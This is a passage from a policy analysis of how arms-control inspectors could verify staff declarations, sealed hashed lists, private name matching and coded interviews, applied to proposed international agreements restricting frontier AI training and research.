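A state could use the same technique to prove that its sealed staff list contained exactly 15 scientists, or that nobody appeared twice, without opening any entry. Inspectors would still have to check that the list matched the laboratory's actual staff.

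Opening one field can reveal what is in others. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, Russia asks about a maintenance operation and learns that it took place in Texas. Because Russia also sees the link to the previous entry, it can work out from the treaty's rules where the warhead was before. Similarly, if only one team at a site could carry out a certain repair, opening the operation field would identify the team.

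In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, the researchers behind the system explain that their first study covered how to keep and exchange information but did not consider on-site inspections.

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, proposes a method that needs neither a treaty nor inspectors. In its example, a state promises to keep 200 of its 300 missile silos empty and publishes a separate hash for each empty silo. Every six months, a public random number, such as one generated by the University of Chile, selects two of the hashes. The state reveals which silos they stand for and shows that one of them is empty while commercial satellites observe. Over ten years, it would reveal up to 40 of its empty silos.

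The state has to open two entries because it might have listed the same silo twice, and different nonces would hide the repetition. This test is weak because, even if every silo on the list appeared twice, the two draws would expose a matching pair only about once in 200 demonstrations. The same weakness would apply to a staff list if a state padded it by repeating engineers.

Patton and Podvig call for a long random number in each entry, but their worked example uses only ten digits. With 300 silos, that leaves three trillion combinations, and a graphics card testing ten billion a second could uncover the whole list in five minutes. They presumably kept the numbers short to fit the page, but a government that copied the example would reveal its list. Their proposal is for a field experiment on silos, which are easier to verify than people because they cannot move.

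### How long a seal lasts

A list of people has to stay secret for decades, because an engineer who is 30 when the state seals the list could still be in danger 40 years later. Few cryptographic methods have stayed secure for that long.

On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These standards are designed to withstand quantum computers.

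Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. A few days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of sensitive systems to look for several kinds of cryptography, including most elliptic curves and pairing-based methods (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*). Garrett notes that an algorithm's absence from the agency's approved list does not mean it is insecure. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Neither Garrett nor Valsorda suggests that hash functions are affected, but the companies have not ruled it out.

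The parts of an escrow depend on different kinds of cryptography, so a weakness in one need not affect the others.

| Part of the escrow | What it depends on | What could happen if that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing the list and opening entries | Hash functions and random nonces | The state could swap entries, or outsiders could recover names |
| Signing each declaration | Digital signatures, often using RSA or elliptic curves | Somebody could forge a declaration, or the state could disown one |
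| Perry and Zhukov's zero-knowledge proofs | Pairings on elliptic curves, as well as hash functions | A state could "prove" something false |
| Sending opened entries, or storing an encrypted list with a custodian | Encryption and the method of sharing keys | Anyone who had copied the messages or the file could read the names |

Only the first row relies on hash functions alone, but it is enough for the basic scheme. The state could hand over the root on paper in front of witnesses instead of signing it electronically, and show opened entries to inspectors in person. If the pairings were broken, the state could fake its zero-knowledge proofs, but the old proofs would not reveal any names.

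Hash functions can also become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers published two documents with the same SHA-1 code, the first such collision for that older standard. A dishonest state could use a collision to prepare two lists with the same root and choose between them later. Philippe and colleagues note that cryptographers had expected the SHA-1 collision for many years. With that much warning, a state could seal its list again with a newer function. There may be less warning in future if AI systems find such weaknesses faster than people did.

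A new seal cannot restore secrecy, because anyone may have kept copies of the old codes. The best protection is a nonce much longer than the code. If the state adds a 512-bit nonce to a name and hashes them into 256 bits, roughly 2²⁵⁶ different nonces would produce the same code for any name an outsider tried, so even unlimited computing power could not show which name was right. Perry and Zhukov give up this protection for convenience by generating all of a state's nonces from one secret key. Anyone who found the key could guess the sealed entries.

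The warhead system joins a code from an American hash function to one from a Russian hash function. A forger would have to break both functions, but a spy would need to reverse only one to learn the name. Philippe and colleagues recommend a more careful way of combining functions, which keeps the list secret as long as one of them is sound.

The state also has to keep the names and nonces in readable form for as long as it may need to open entries, so a thief who copied that file could read the names without breaking any encryption. When the agreement ends, the state can destroy the nonces so that nobody can use the unopened codes to test a guess.

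## What proposed AI agreements would need to know about people

An agreement on advanced AI might not need a staff list, sealed or open. If it only limits what large data centres may do, inspectors can mostly count and monitor chips. But if it also bans some kinds of research, they have to find out what particular people are working on.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would do both. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would ban any training run (the computation that gives an AI model its abilities) of more than 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

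Three other proposals, published between 2024 and 2026, describe ways to verify such rules. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote or co-wrote two of them and the draft treaty, so where those three documents agree, it is partly because they share an author.

### Limits on large computing sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three monitor the chips, using security features built into the hardware, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

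A determined state could probably evade the chip-based layers until engineers have done much more work on them. The layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and an interview depends on how well the person being questioned can lie. Inspectors would therefore rely on staff most in the early years and could perhaps ask for fewer names as the devices improved.

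Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing to be narrow in scope and not public. An employee could then report a hidden training run without gaining general permission to disclose company secrets. They also warn that governments could abuse better lie-detection technology.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses three goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and checking that a model's test results are genuine. None of these inherently requires a list of staff. To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. To rule out a large training run, a data centre could keep a record of what its chips had done and show that they had too little time left over for one.

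Suppose a site has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cannot account for 100,000 of its 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. At half their rated speed, the chips could carry out just under 2 × 10²³ operations in that time, well below the draft treaty's limit. If the same gap occurred six months in a row, the total could just exceed the limit, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps. They could do these calculations without knowing who worked at the site.

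Scher and Thiergart still expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, because they can help check many kinds of claims, including claims about how a company develops its models.

### Limits on research

The draft treaty restricts research because better methods would gradually make a limit on computation ineffective. Its drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would need fewer than 4 × 10²³ three years later, and a company could train it without breaking the limit.

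Research leaves much less physical trace than a large training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024. About half of those techniques took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

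The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside its monitored sites. A team doing banned research could use such a cluster without drawing enough power to attract attention. Inspectors would have to rely on the team's members, their notes and messages, and colleagues who noticed that they had changed jobs.

Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a small team can get only so far before it needs more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to find. Under the draft treaty, any training run above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they would have evidence of banned research without knowing who had done it. But this check covers only the computers inspectors can see, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

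The number of people inspectors would have to deal with depends on whom the agreement covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 people publicly credited as contributors to six models, then allowed for companies that publish no such lists. If inspectors interviewed all 5,000 once a year, they would have to see 20 people every working day. If the agreement covered everyone who attends the main AI conferences, about 70,000 people, they would have to see 280 a day. The researchers who are critical to the most advanced models probably number only in the hundreds.

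Information about people will also become less useful as AI systems take over research. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but Scher expects that it will eventually need only chips. An outside assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with the assessment. AI systems are easier to copy and hide than researchers, though Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections.

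### What the proposals ask of researchers

The draft treaty suggests three ways to check that researchers are obeying the ban. American and Chinese officials would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or who work in neighbouring fields. A technical body set up by the treaty would coordinate the interviews and track where these people work. The two governments would also place auditors inside organisations that could easily return to banned work, such as former AI laboratories.

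In his 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 measures, some of them more intrusive. Companies could have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Governments could run sting operations, offering people jobs on fake secret projects to see who accepted. A researcher who received such an offer could not tell whether it came from the police or a foreign intelligence service.

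Both the draft treaty and Scher's paper suggest that a researcher's own government could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. As with the similar rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this oversight would make it hard for a researcher to reveal a secret project that her government was running.

The proposals address that problem mainly through whistleblower programmes. Scher would give informants anonymous channels and perhaps money, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty does not include rewards, and according to its commentary, governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

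The draft treaty's protections for whistleblowers are otherwise broad. They cover employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, and relatives at risk. Governments may not dismiss, threaten or imprison them or cancel their visas, and must offer them asylum and safe travel. Secrecy agreements cannot stop them from reporting a violation. The technical body and governments may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and an unauthorised disclosure would violate the treaty.

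Researchers who only attend an interview, or whose jobs the technical body tracks, get much less protection. The technical body must keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible" when it reports to the treaty's Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China. During short-notice inspections, inspectors must take "absolute care" with the inspected state's sensitive information. That duty would cover a staff list if the state considered it sensitive, but the draft does not mention employees' safety.

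Another paragraph of the same article undermines these protections. It requires the technical body to give the United States and China, unfiltered, all the information it receives or generates that is relevant to compliance. Suppose a Chinese engineer sends the technical body a signed report of a hidden data centre. The body would have to pass the report to Beijing because it is relevant to compliance, but it would also have to protect her identity. The article has no rule for choosing between these duties. The same conflict would arise with Washington if an American engineer made such a report.

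A whistleblower would be safer using the anonymous channel because the technical body would not have her name to pass on, although details in her report might still identify her. Interviewees could not protect themselves in this way. In 1991 the United Nations apologised to Iraq after inspectors reported directly to one government, whereas under the proposed agreement direct reporting to two governments would be routine.

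The drafters proposed automatic sharing because they thought neither the US nor the Chinese government would accept the treaty without being able to examine the evidence itself. But both governments could check whether a data centre existed without knowing who had reported it. Negotiators could keep most of the benefit of automatic sharing by exempting the identities of whistleblowers and interviewees, and requiring a government to justify each request for a name.

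### Outside evaluators in AI companies

Some AI companies already let outsiders work in their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data, including headcounts, to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

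Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published findings, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the terms of an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could also have blocked publication, but it made no redactions.

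White refused to give the parliamentary committee the unredacted assessment, saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, asking to see the unredacted assessment in confidence by 11 December.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team had limited access but was allowed to explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mowshowitz's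 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Under these company arrangements, the company negotiates who comes in and what they can see, and the evaluators work for independent organisations. Under the draft treaty, however, the auditors at an American company could include Chinese officials. Employees who speak freely to METR might be far more guarded with those officials.

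Anthropic said it made its redactions to protect information useful to competitors, so the redactions offer little guidance on protecting staff. METR's own rules may be more useful. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. An inspectorate could likewise refer to the people it interviewed by codename and reveal their identities only to the inspectors directly involved.

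### Which checks need names

The proposals do not sort their measures by the staff information they require, but most fall fairly clearly into one of three groups.

| Staff information needed | Checks |
|---|---|
| None | Locating and counting chips, checking what they are running, reviewing training methods, testing models for unexplained improvements |
| Numbers or posts | Seeing whether a company has closed its research teams, deciding where to place auditors, checking that compliance statements come from different divisions |
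| Identified people | Interviewing researchers, following specialists who leave, protecting a known whistleblower, searching a suspect's files |

The checks in the first row can still expose names by accident. The draft treaty's register of chips lists their location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, none of which identifies an employee. But the treaty also requires companies to submit their training code, and programmers' names often appear in the code or its revision history. A company could remove the names before submitting the code. Scher suggests having an AI system review the code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would see less of it.

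Scher's 28 measures don't include a staff count, although one would help with some of them. Under the kind of agreement he envisions, a company such as OpenAI could keep running its existing models but would have to stop developing more advanced ones. If 300 of its staff still held jobs training new models a year later, inspectors would have good reason to ask what they were doing.

If the number fell from 300 to 20, the count would not show where the other 280 people had gone. They might be working on medical software or in a secret laboratory, and inspectors could find out only by tracking individuals. The draft treaty's precedent for this is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Its approach has an advantage over surveillance because scientists who want grants have a reason to tell the Center where they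 work.

Compliance statements fall between the second and third rows. Job titles are enough to show that five signatories come from different divisions, but a prosecutor would need the name of any signatory who lied.

Inspectors would need the names of researchers most at the start of the ban. Many researchers would lose their jobs at about the same time, and a government planning a secret project could recruit from thousands of them.

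## Three kinds of staff declaration tested on an AI agreement

Suppose the ban has just taken effect. An American company has 1,000 employees, and the 300 who trained new models must stop that work. An international inspectorate wants information about the company's staff. The company could make an aggregated declaration (totals for each team), a role-based one (1,000 posts and their duties) or an escrowed one (1,000 sealed entries, each with a name and a post).

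None of the four AI proposals compares these options, and no inspectorate appears to have tried them on AI researchers. Any comparison must therefore rely mostly on reasoning about how each declaration works, with a little evidence from Iraq and from tax investigators.

### Five tasks for inspectors

The table covers five tasks for which inspectors might use a staff declaration. The "leak" column assumes that somebody steals the inspectorate's files, and "state" includes a company acting on its government's orders.

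| Task | Declaration | What inspectors learn | What a leak reveals | How the state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing growth or a sudden loss of specialists | Aggregated | The size of each team and how it changes | How many specialists the company has in each field | Report false totals or move people to contractors |
| | Role-based | Which posts have appeared or gone | Posts that very few people could fill | Rename posts |
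| | Escrowed | Nothing until the state opens entries or proves a total | Nothing, from the published code alone | Keep people on the list after they leave |
| Checking that a team does its stated work | Aggregated | Whether the team's size is plausible | Roughly how the company divides its effort | Hide researchers in a large, ordinary team |
| | Role-based | Duties to compare with code and chip use | How the company organises its work | Write harmless duties |
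| | Escrowed | Whether employees' accounts match their entries | Names and posts in the opened entries | Coach the employees |
| Choosing interviewees at random | Aggregated | Nothing, because there is no list to draw from | Totals only | Choose the interviewees itself |
| | Role-based | Which post to call, but not who holds it | Which posts inspectors called | Send a coached stand-in |
| | Escrowed | A person whose entry predates the draw | The names drawn | Leave people off the list |
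| Following people who leave | Aggregated | Only the net change | Which teams are shrinking | Hire replacements |
| | Role-based | Which posts fell vacant | Which specialists may want work | Refill the posts |
| | Escrowed | Whether a leaver is on another employer's list | The careers of the people traced | Keep paying someone who works elsewhere |
| Investigating a named suspicion | Aggregated | Nothing about the person | Nothing about the person | It has no need to |
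| | Role-based | Whether the alleged post exists | Which post inspectors asked about | Rename the post |
| | Escrowed | Whether the person is on the list, and in what post | The name, and the fact that inspectors asked | Refuse to open the entry |

Totals are enough for the first task if the change is large, such as a fall from 300 people to 20. But if 60 experienced researchers leave for a secret laboratory and the company hires 60 graduates, neither the total nor a list of posts would change. Sealed lists could reveal the turnover if the company sealed a new one every year and proved how many names it shared with the previous year's, without opening either. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle do this, but nobody seems to have proposed using them this way for staff.

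Declarations of posts and duties help most with checking a team's work, because inspectors can compare the declared duties with other evidence. Scher suggests that companies keep records of meetings, code changes and computing work, and hand over selected ones on request. If a post's declared duty is to keep the chatbot running but the person in it starts training experiments every week, the records contradict the declaration.

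Employees can also check the declaration themselves. Baker and colleagues describe a room in which an employee reads the claims about her own work on a computer while a company representative and an inspector supervise. Neither supervisor can see the screen, so the company knows that the inspector has not read its secrets, and the employee is harder for the representative to intimidate.

A list of posts is seriously flawed as a basis for random interviews because when inspectors call the holder of post 412, the company decides whom to send. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could spot an impostor by looking at publications and social media, testing whether the person knows what the job requires, and checking whether the company has declared a normal number of people for that role. An impostor might also tell the inspectors about the deception. A sealed entry is a stronger check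 because the company must write down a name before it knows which entries the inspectors will draw.

Only declarations that identify staff can show where people go when they leave. According to *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003), UNMOVIC asked for Iraq's list of weapons experts partly because it could be useful to learn that they now had peaceful jobs. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could check whether people who left one company's sealed list had joined another's. If 60 people left and 51 of them appeared on another list, the inspectors would have nine to ask about. Some of the nine may have retired or joined a bank that does not have to declare its staff.

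Asking about a named suspect is the task most dangerous to the person concerned, who may be innocent. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The same judge could decide whether inspectors had enough evidence to ask about a named person.

### Drawing names from a sealed list

Suppose 20 of the company's 1,000 employees are doing banned work and all 20 are on the sealed list. The inspectors draw 50 entries at random and interview those people. The chance of missing all 20 is the number of ways to choose 50 people from the other 980, divided by the number of ways to choose 50 from the full 1,000:

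C(980, 50) / C(1,000, 50) ≈ 0.35

With 50 interviews, the inspectors have about a 65% chance of reaching at least one of the 20 people doing banned work. With 100 interviews, the chance rises to about 88%. Smaller projects are much harder to find. If only five people were doing banned work, 50 interviews would reach at least one of them about 23% of the time.

An interview with one of the 20 might not expose the project. If each of them had a 30% chance of giving something away in an interview, 50 interviews would expose the project only about 26% of the time. Nobody knows how likely AI researchers would be to give something away, and it would depend on how well the company had coached them.

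Knowing people's roles would make the draw more effective. If all 20 belonged to the group of 300 who used to train models, 50 interviews within that group would have about a 98% chance of reaching at least one of them. But a company that expected this would list them as product engineers. The inspectors could hedge by drawing 40 people from the 300 and 10 from the other 700. They would then have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the 20 if the company had listed them all among the 300, and a 25% chance if it had listed them all among the 700.

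If the company left the 20 off the list, inspectors would have no chance of drawing any of them, however many entries they drew. Omission is the obvious way to cheat, and a random draw gives a company a reason to do it. Inspectors would have to look for omitted people in other ways, such as making spot checks in the building or comparing the number of entries with payroll and tax records.

Random draws also gradually expose the staff. If inspectors draw 50 people a year from the same 1,000 employees, with each year's draw independent of the last, each employee has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of never being chosen in ten years. About 400 people will therefore have had their entries opened. If the inspectorate keeps all these names, a hacker could steal them together with notes of what each person said.

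Excluding people after their first interview would be a mistake. Inspectors would then interview 500 different people in ten years instead of about 400, and a secret project could safely recruit anyone already interviewed. Interviewing the same 50 people every year would expose far fewer, but the company would know exactly whom to keep away from banned work. It would be better to delete names after two years, so that the inspectorate never held more than 100 from this company's random draws.

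### Interviews under a code

The inspectorate could avoid holding the names. Suppose the inspectors draw entry 700. The company opens it in an interview room on its premises, and an inspector checks it against the published code and the person's identity card. The opened entry then goes into a safe on the site. The inspectors' notes refer only to "interviewee 700" and the person's post, so a hacker who broke into the inspectorate's headquarters would find no name.

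Parts of this arrangement already exist. The OPCW lets inspectors leave sensitive papers locked up at a chemical plant, and METR uses codenames for unreleased AI models. No inspectorate is known to have combined these practices to interview AI researchers, so coded interviews are still a proposal.

The notes could identify someone even without a name. If interviewee 700 mentions that she moved from Google in 2024 to improve a particular training method, her former colleagues will know who she is. The inspectors could record only whether her answers matched the declaration, and leave the details in the safe. They should also use new codes every year, because reusing a code would link a person's interviews into a career history, which is easier to recognise than a single interview.

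An inspector can still remember a name. For the similar problem of inspectors who read a company's code, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspectors might live on site and have limited communication with their home country. This could protect names too, but few people would want to live like that for long. Resident inspectors are practical under normal conditions. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. But they work for their own country's regulator, so a leak to a foreign government is less of a worry.

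### Matching names in private

Outside evidence can reveal people a company has left out of its declaration, which interviews cannot do. Suppose inspectors have the names of 40 people they believe work at the company, gathered from publications, defectors and an informant. If the inspectors asked the company about each person, it would learn whom they knew about and might guess who the informant was.

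Private set intersection could avoid this. *Private Information Retrieval and Its Applications* (2023) describes it as a way for two parties to find the items their lists have in common without revealing anything about the remaining items. The inspectors' computer and the company's would exchange scrambled data, and the inspectors might learn that 37 of their 40 names were on the sealed list. The company need not learn any of the 40 names.

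When inspectors openly compare a state's list with another, the state can add the names it left out. After a meeting with Blix in Baghdad, Iraq added about 80 names to its short list of weapons experts. Private matching against a sealed list would have given Iraq no clues about which names to add.

Tax and financial-crime investigators already use a form of private matching. In FCInet, which governments developed, an agency turns its data into a coded filter and chooses which foreign agencies receive it. A receiving agency compares the filter with its own records, and the system reveals only the matches. The filters can include names and dates of birth, according to Geelhoed and Hoving's *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (2021).

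The European Union's financial intelligence units, which handle reports of suspicious transactions, use the same matching technique on a network called FIU.net. A unit can find out in real time whether another country already knows of a suspect (IFC Review, *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live*). The Egmont Group, an international association of such units, has also invited companies to build a matching system that would hide the list of people a unit was asking about (*Request for Proposals*).

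These systems show that private matching of people is practical between agencies that cooperate, but they would be less safe between rivals. An agency that receives an FCInet filter chooses what data to compare with it. If the filter held a company's staff list, a hostile intelligence service could check the names of every published AI researcher against it and collect the matches.

*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that would let governments that distrust each other compare their secret stockpiles of software flaws. It would identify any flaws that more than one government holds, so that those governments could consider disclosing them. The design assumes that all but one of the participants may be cheating. It does not rely on secure areas inside computer chips, because governments would then have to trust the countries that make the chips not to build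 in back doors. ExTRUST is a research design, and nobody appears to have adapted it for staff lists.

Names would be hard to match. Matching works only if both sides write an item in exactly the same way, and Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that two governments could describe the same flaw differently. One person's name may have several spellings, and a Chinese name in Latin letters can belong to thousands of people. Identity numbers would be more reliable, but a defector is unlikely to know a colleague's number. If a name is missing, the other government should therefore ask about it rather than make an accusation.

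Both sides could also cheat. Inspectors could submit the names of 70,000 people who attend AI conferences and learn which of them work at the company. Matching would therefore need the judge's approval, as a direct question would, and perhaps a limit of 50 names a year. A company could enter a different list from the one it had sealed, so it would have to prove that the two were the same. Even an honest match creates sensitive information, because the inspectors now know that 37 of their suspicions were right. They could reduce this risk by first asking only for the number of missing names.

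### Combining the three

A company could prepare all three declarations from the same 1,000 entries. Every government in the agreement would receive totals given as ranges. Inspectors would read the list of posts at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions. Each name would stay sealed on site unless a random draw or a judge's order required the company to open that entry.

Suppose the ban allows the company to keep its 300 training specialists for a year while it moves them to other work. After three months, the total has fallen to 240. The other governments can see that the team is shrinking. The inspectors read the list of posts at the offices and find that most of the vacant posts involved making training more efficient, a skill that a secret project would need.

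The company proves that 51 of the 60 people who left are on other companies' sealed lists, without identifying them. The inspectors then ask the judge to let them see the remaining nine names. The company opens those entries on site, and the inspectors find that four people have retired, three work for a hospital and one has moved abroad. They cannot trace the ninth, so they ask for an interview.

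In this example the inspectors learned nine names instead of 1,000, and each step gave them a reason for the next. A hacker who broke into a foreign ministry's systems would find only the totals, and one who broke into the inspectorate's would find codes and notes. The full list would stay with the company, whose payroll already contains the same names, so keeping the sealed entries there would add little risk as long as the company protected them at least as well as its payroll.

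Checking the three declarations against each other would catch clumsy lies, such as a total that did not match the number of sealed entries. A company could still leave the same 20 people out of all three without being caught, so the combined system would also need building checks and outside evidence.

Combining the three declarations would also cost more than using any one alone. An agreement could start with totals and a sealed list, which need no new technology, and add private matching once both governments had tested it. If the governments never trusted the matching software, inspectors could still ask about a few names in person, with the judge's permission.

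### Objections from the AI industry

Job titles are a poor guide to what people do at an AI company. At several leading companies, researchers and engineers share the title "member of technical staff", and someone who trains models may move to building a product within months. Companies also don't define contributors consistently. Baker and colleagues counted 85 "core contributors" among the 287 people credited for OpenAI's GPT-4, and 712 among the 1,254 credited for Google DeepMind's Gemini.

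A declaration could instead record what each person has permission to do, such as change the training code or start a run on more than a certain number of chips. Companies' computer systems usually log such permissions, so inspectors could check them. This would work well for large training runs but would do little to reveal a researcher testing an idea on eight chips at home.

Baker and colleagues think that even if AI systems do most of the research, companies may still need leaders, people to oversee the systems, and workers to build and maintain data centres. A future declaration might therefore cover more electricians and fewer researchers. An electrician may know nothing about training methods but can tell an inspector about an undeclared data centre.

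Some specialists are easy to identify however the company describes them. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Only a handful of groups are very good at finding ways to attack chips, and they know each other. An entry for "chip attack specialist" at a named company would therefore identify someone almost as well as a name.

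The company could use a broader description, such as "security engineer", in the list of posts and put the speciality in the sealed entry. Inspectors would then be slower to notice if the company's only chip attack specialist left. In a field this small, it may be simpler to offer every leading researcher a confidential meeting. Their identities are already public, so the inspectorate would mainly need to protect what they said.

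Governments would sign the agreement, but companies hold the staff records. This is manageable, since governments already collect declarations from private chemical plants, though they would need laws requiring AI companies to submit them too. Deciding which companies to include would be harder. OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors apparently leaves out the Microsoft staff who helped with the computing infrastructure. Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker TSMC each have about 100,000 employees, too many to interview. Baker and colleagues would focus on the most relevant employees, but a state could then hide people among the rest.

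Privacy law would restrict these declarations but need not prevent them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, coded data are still personal data for anyone who can link them to a person, so replacing names with numbers would not exempt a company from the law. Governments would have to pass laws that allowed the declarations, limited their use and set a date for deleting them.

A European Union (2024) regulation similarly lets staff of the EU's anti-money-laundering authority match data during a joint investigation if all the participating units expressly agree. After a match, the authority shares the underlying information only as far as whoever provided it has authorised and the investigation requires. An AI agreement could copy these limits, but it could not let a company under suspicion veto a match.

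Retaliation by an interviewee's own government is the hardest problem. Coded interviews protect people if the inspectorate is hacked, but their employer still knows who was interviewed because it has to fetch them from their desks. If inspectors interview 50 of 1,000 employees, and 20 of the 1,000 belong to a secret project, the inspectors will on average meet one member of the project (50 × 20 / 1,000). If the inspectors raid the project a week later, its managers will have a good idea who told them about it.

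Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to a nearby building controlled by the inspectors, for visits of equal length. If all 1,000 employees went, the managers would have 20 suspects instead of one. Three interviewers, spending half an hour with each employee, would need about a month. The inspectors could also look for a second source, such as power records, before acting on what they had heard.

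Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of safety, and think governments could arrange this within a year. But inviting someone to an interview abroad can put them in danger, and the asylum offered in the draft treaty is of little use if a government stops their family from leaving.

Making private interviews compulsory for every employee would also help with the problem UNMOVIC had in Iraq, where the people it invited refused to speak to inspectors alone. Attending would not look like disloyalty if everyone had to do it.
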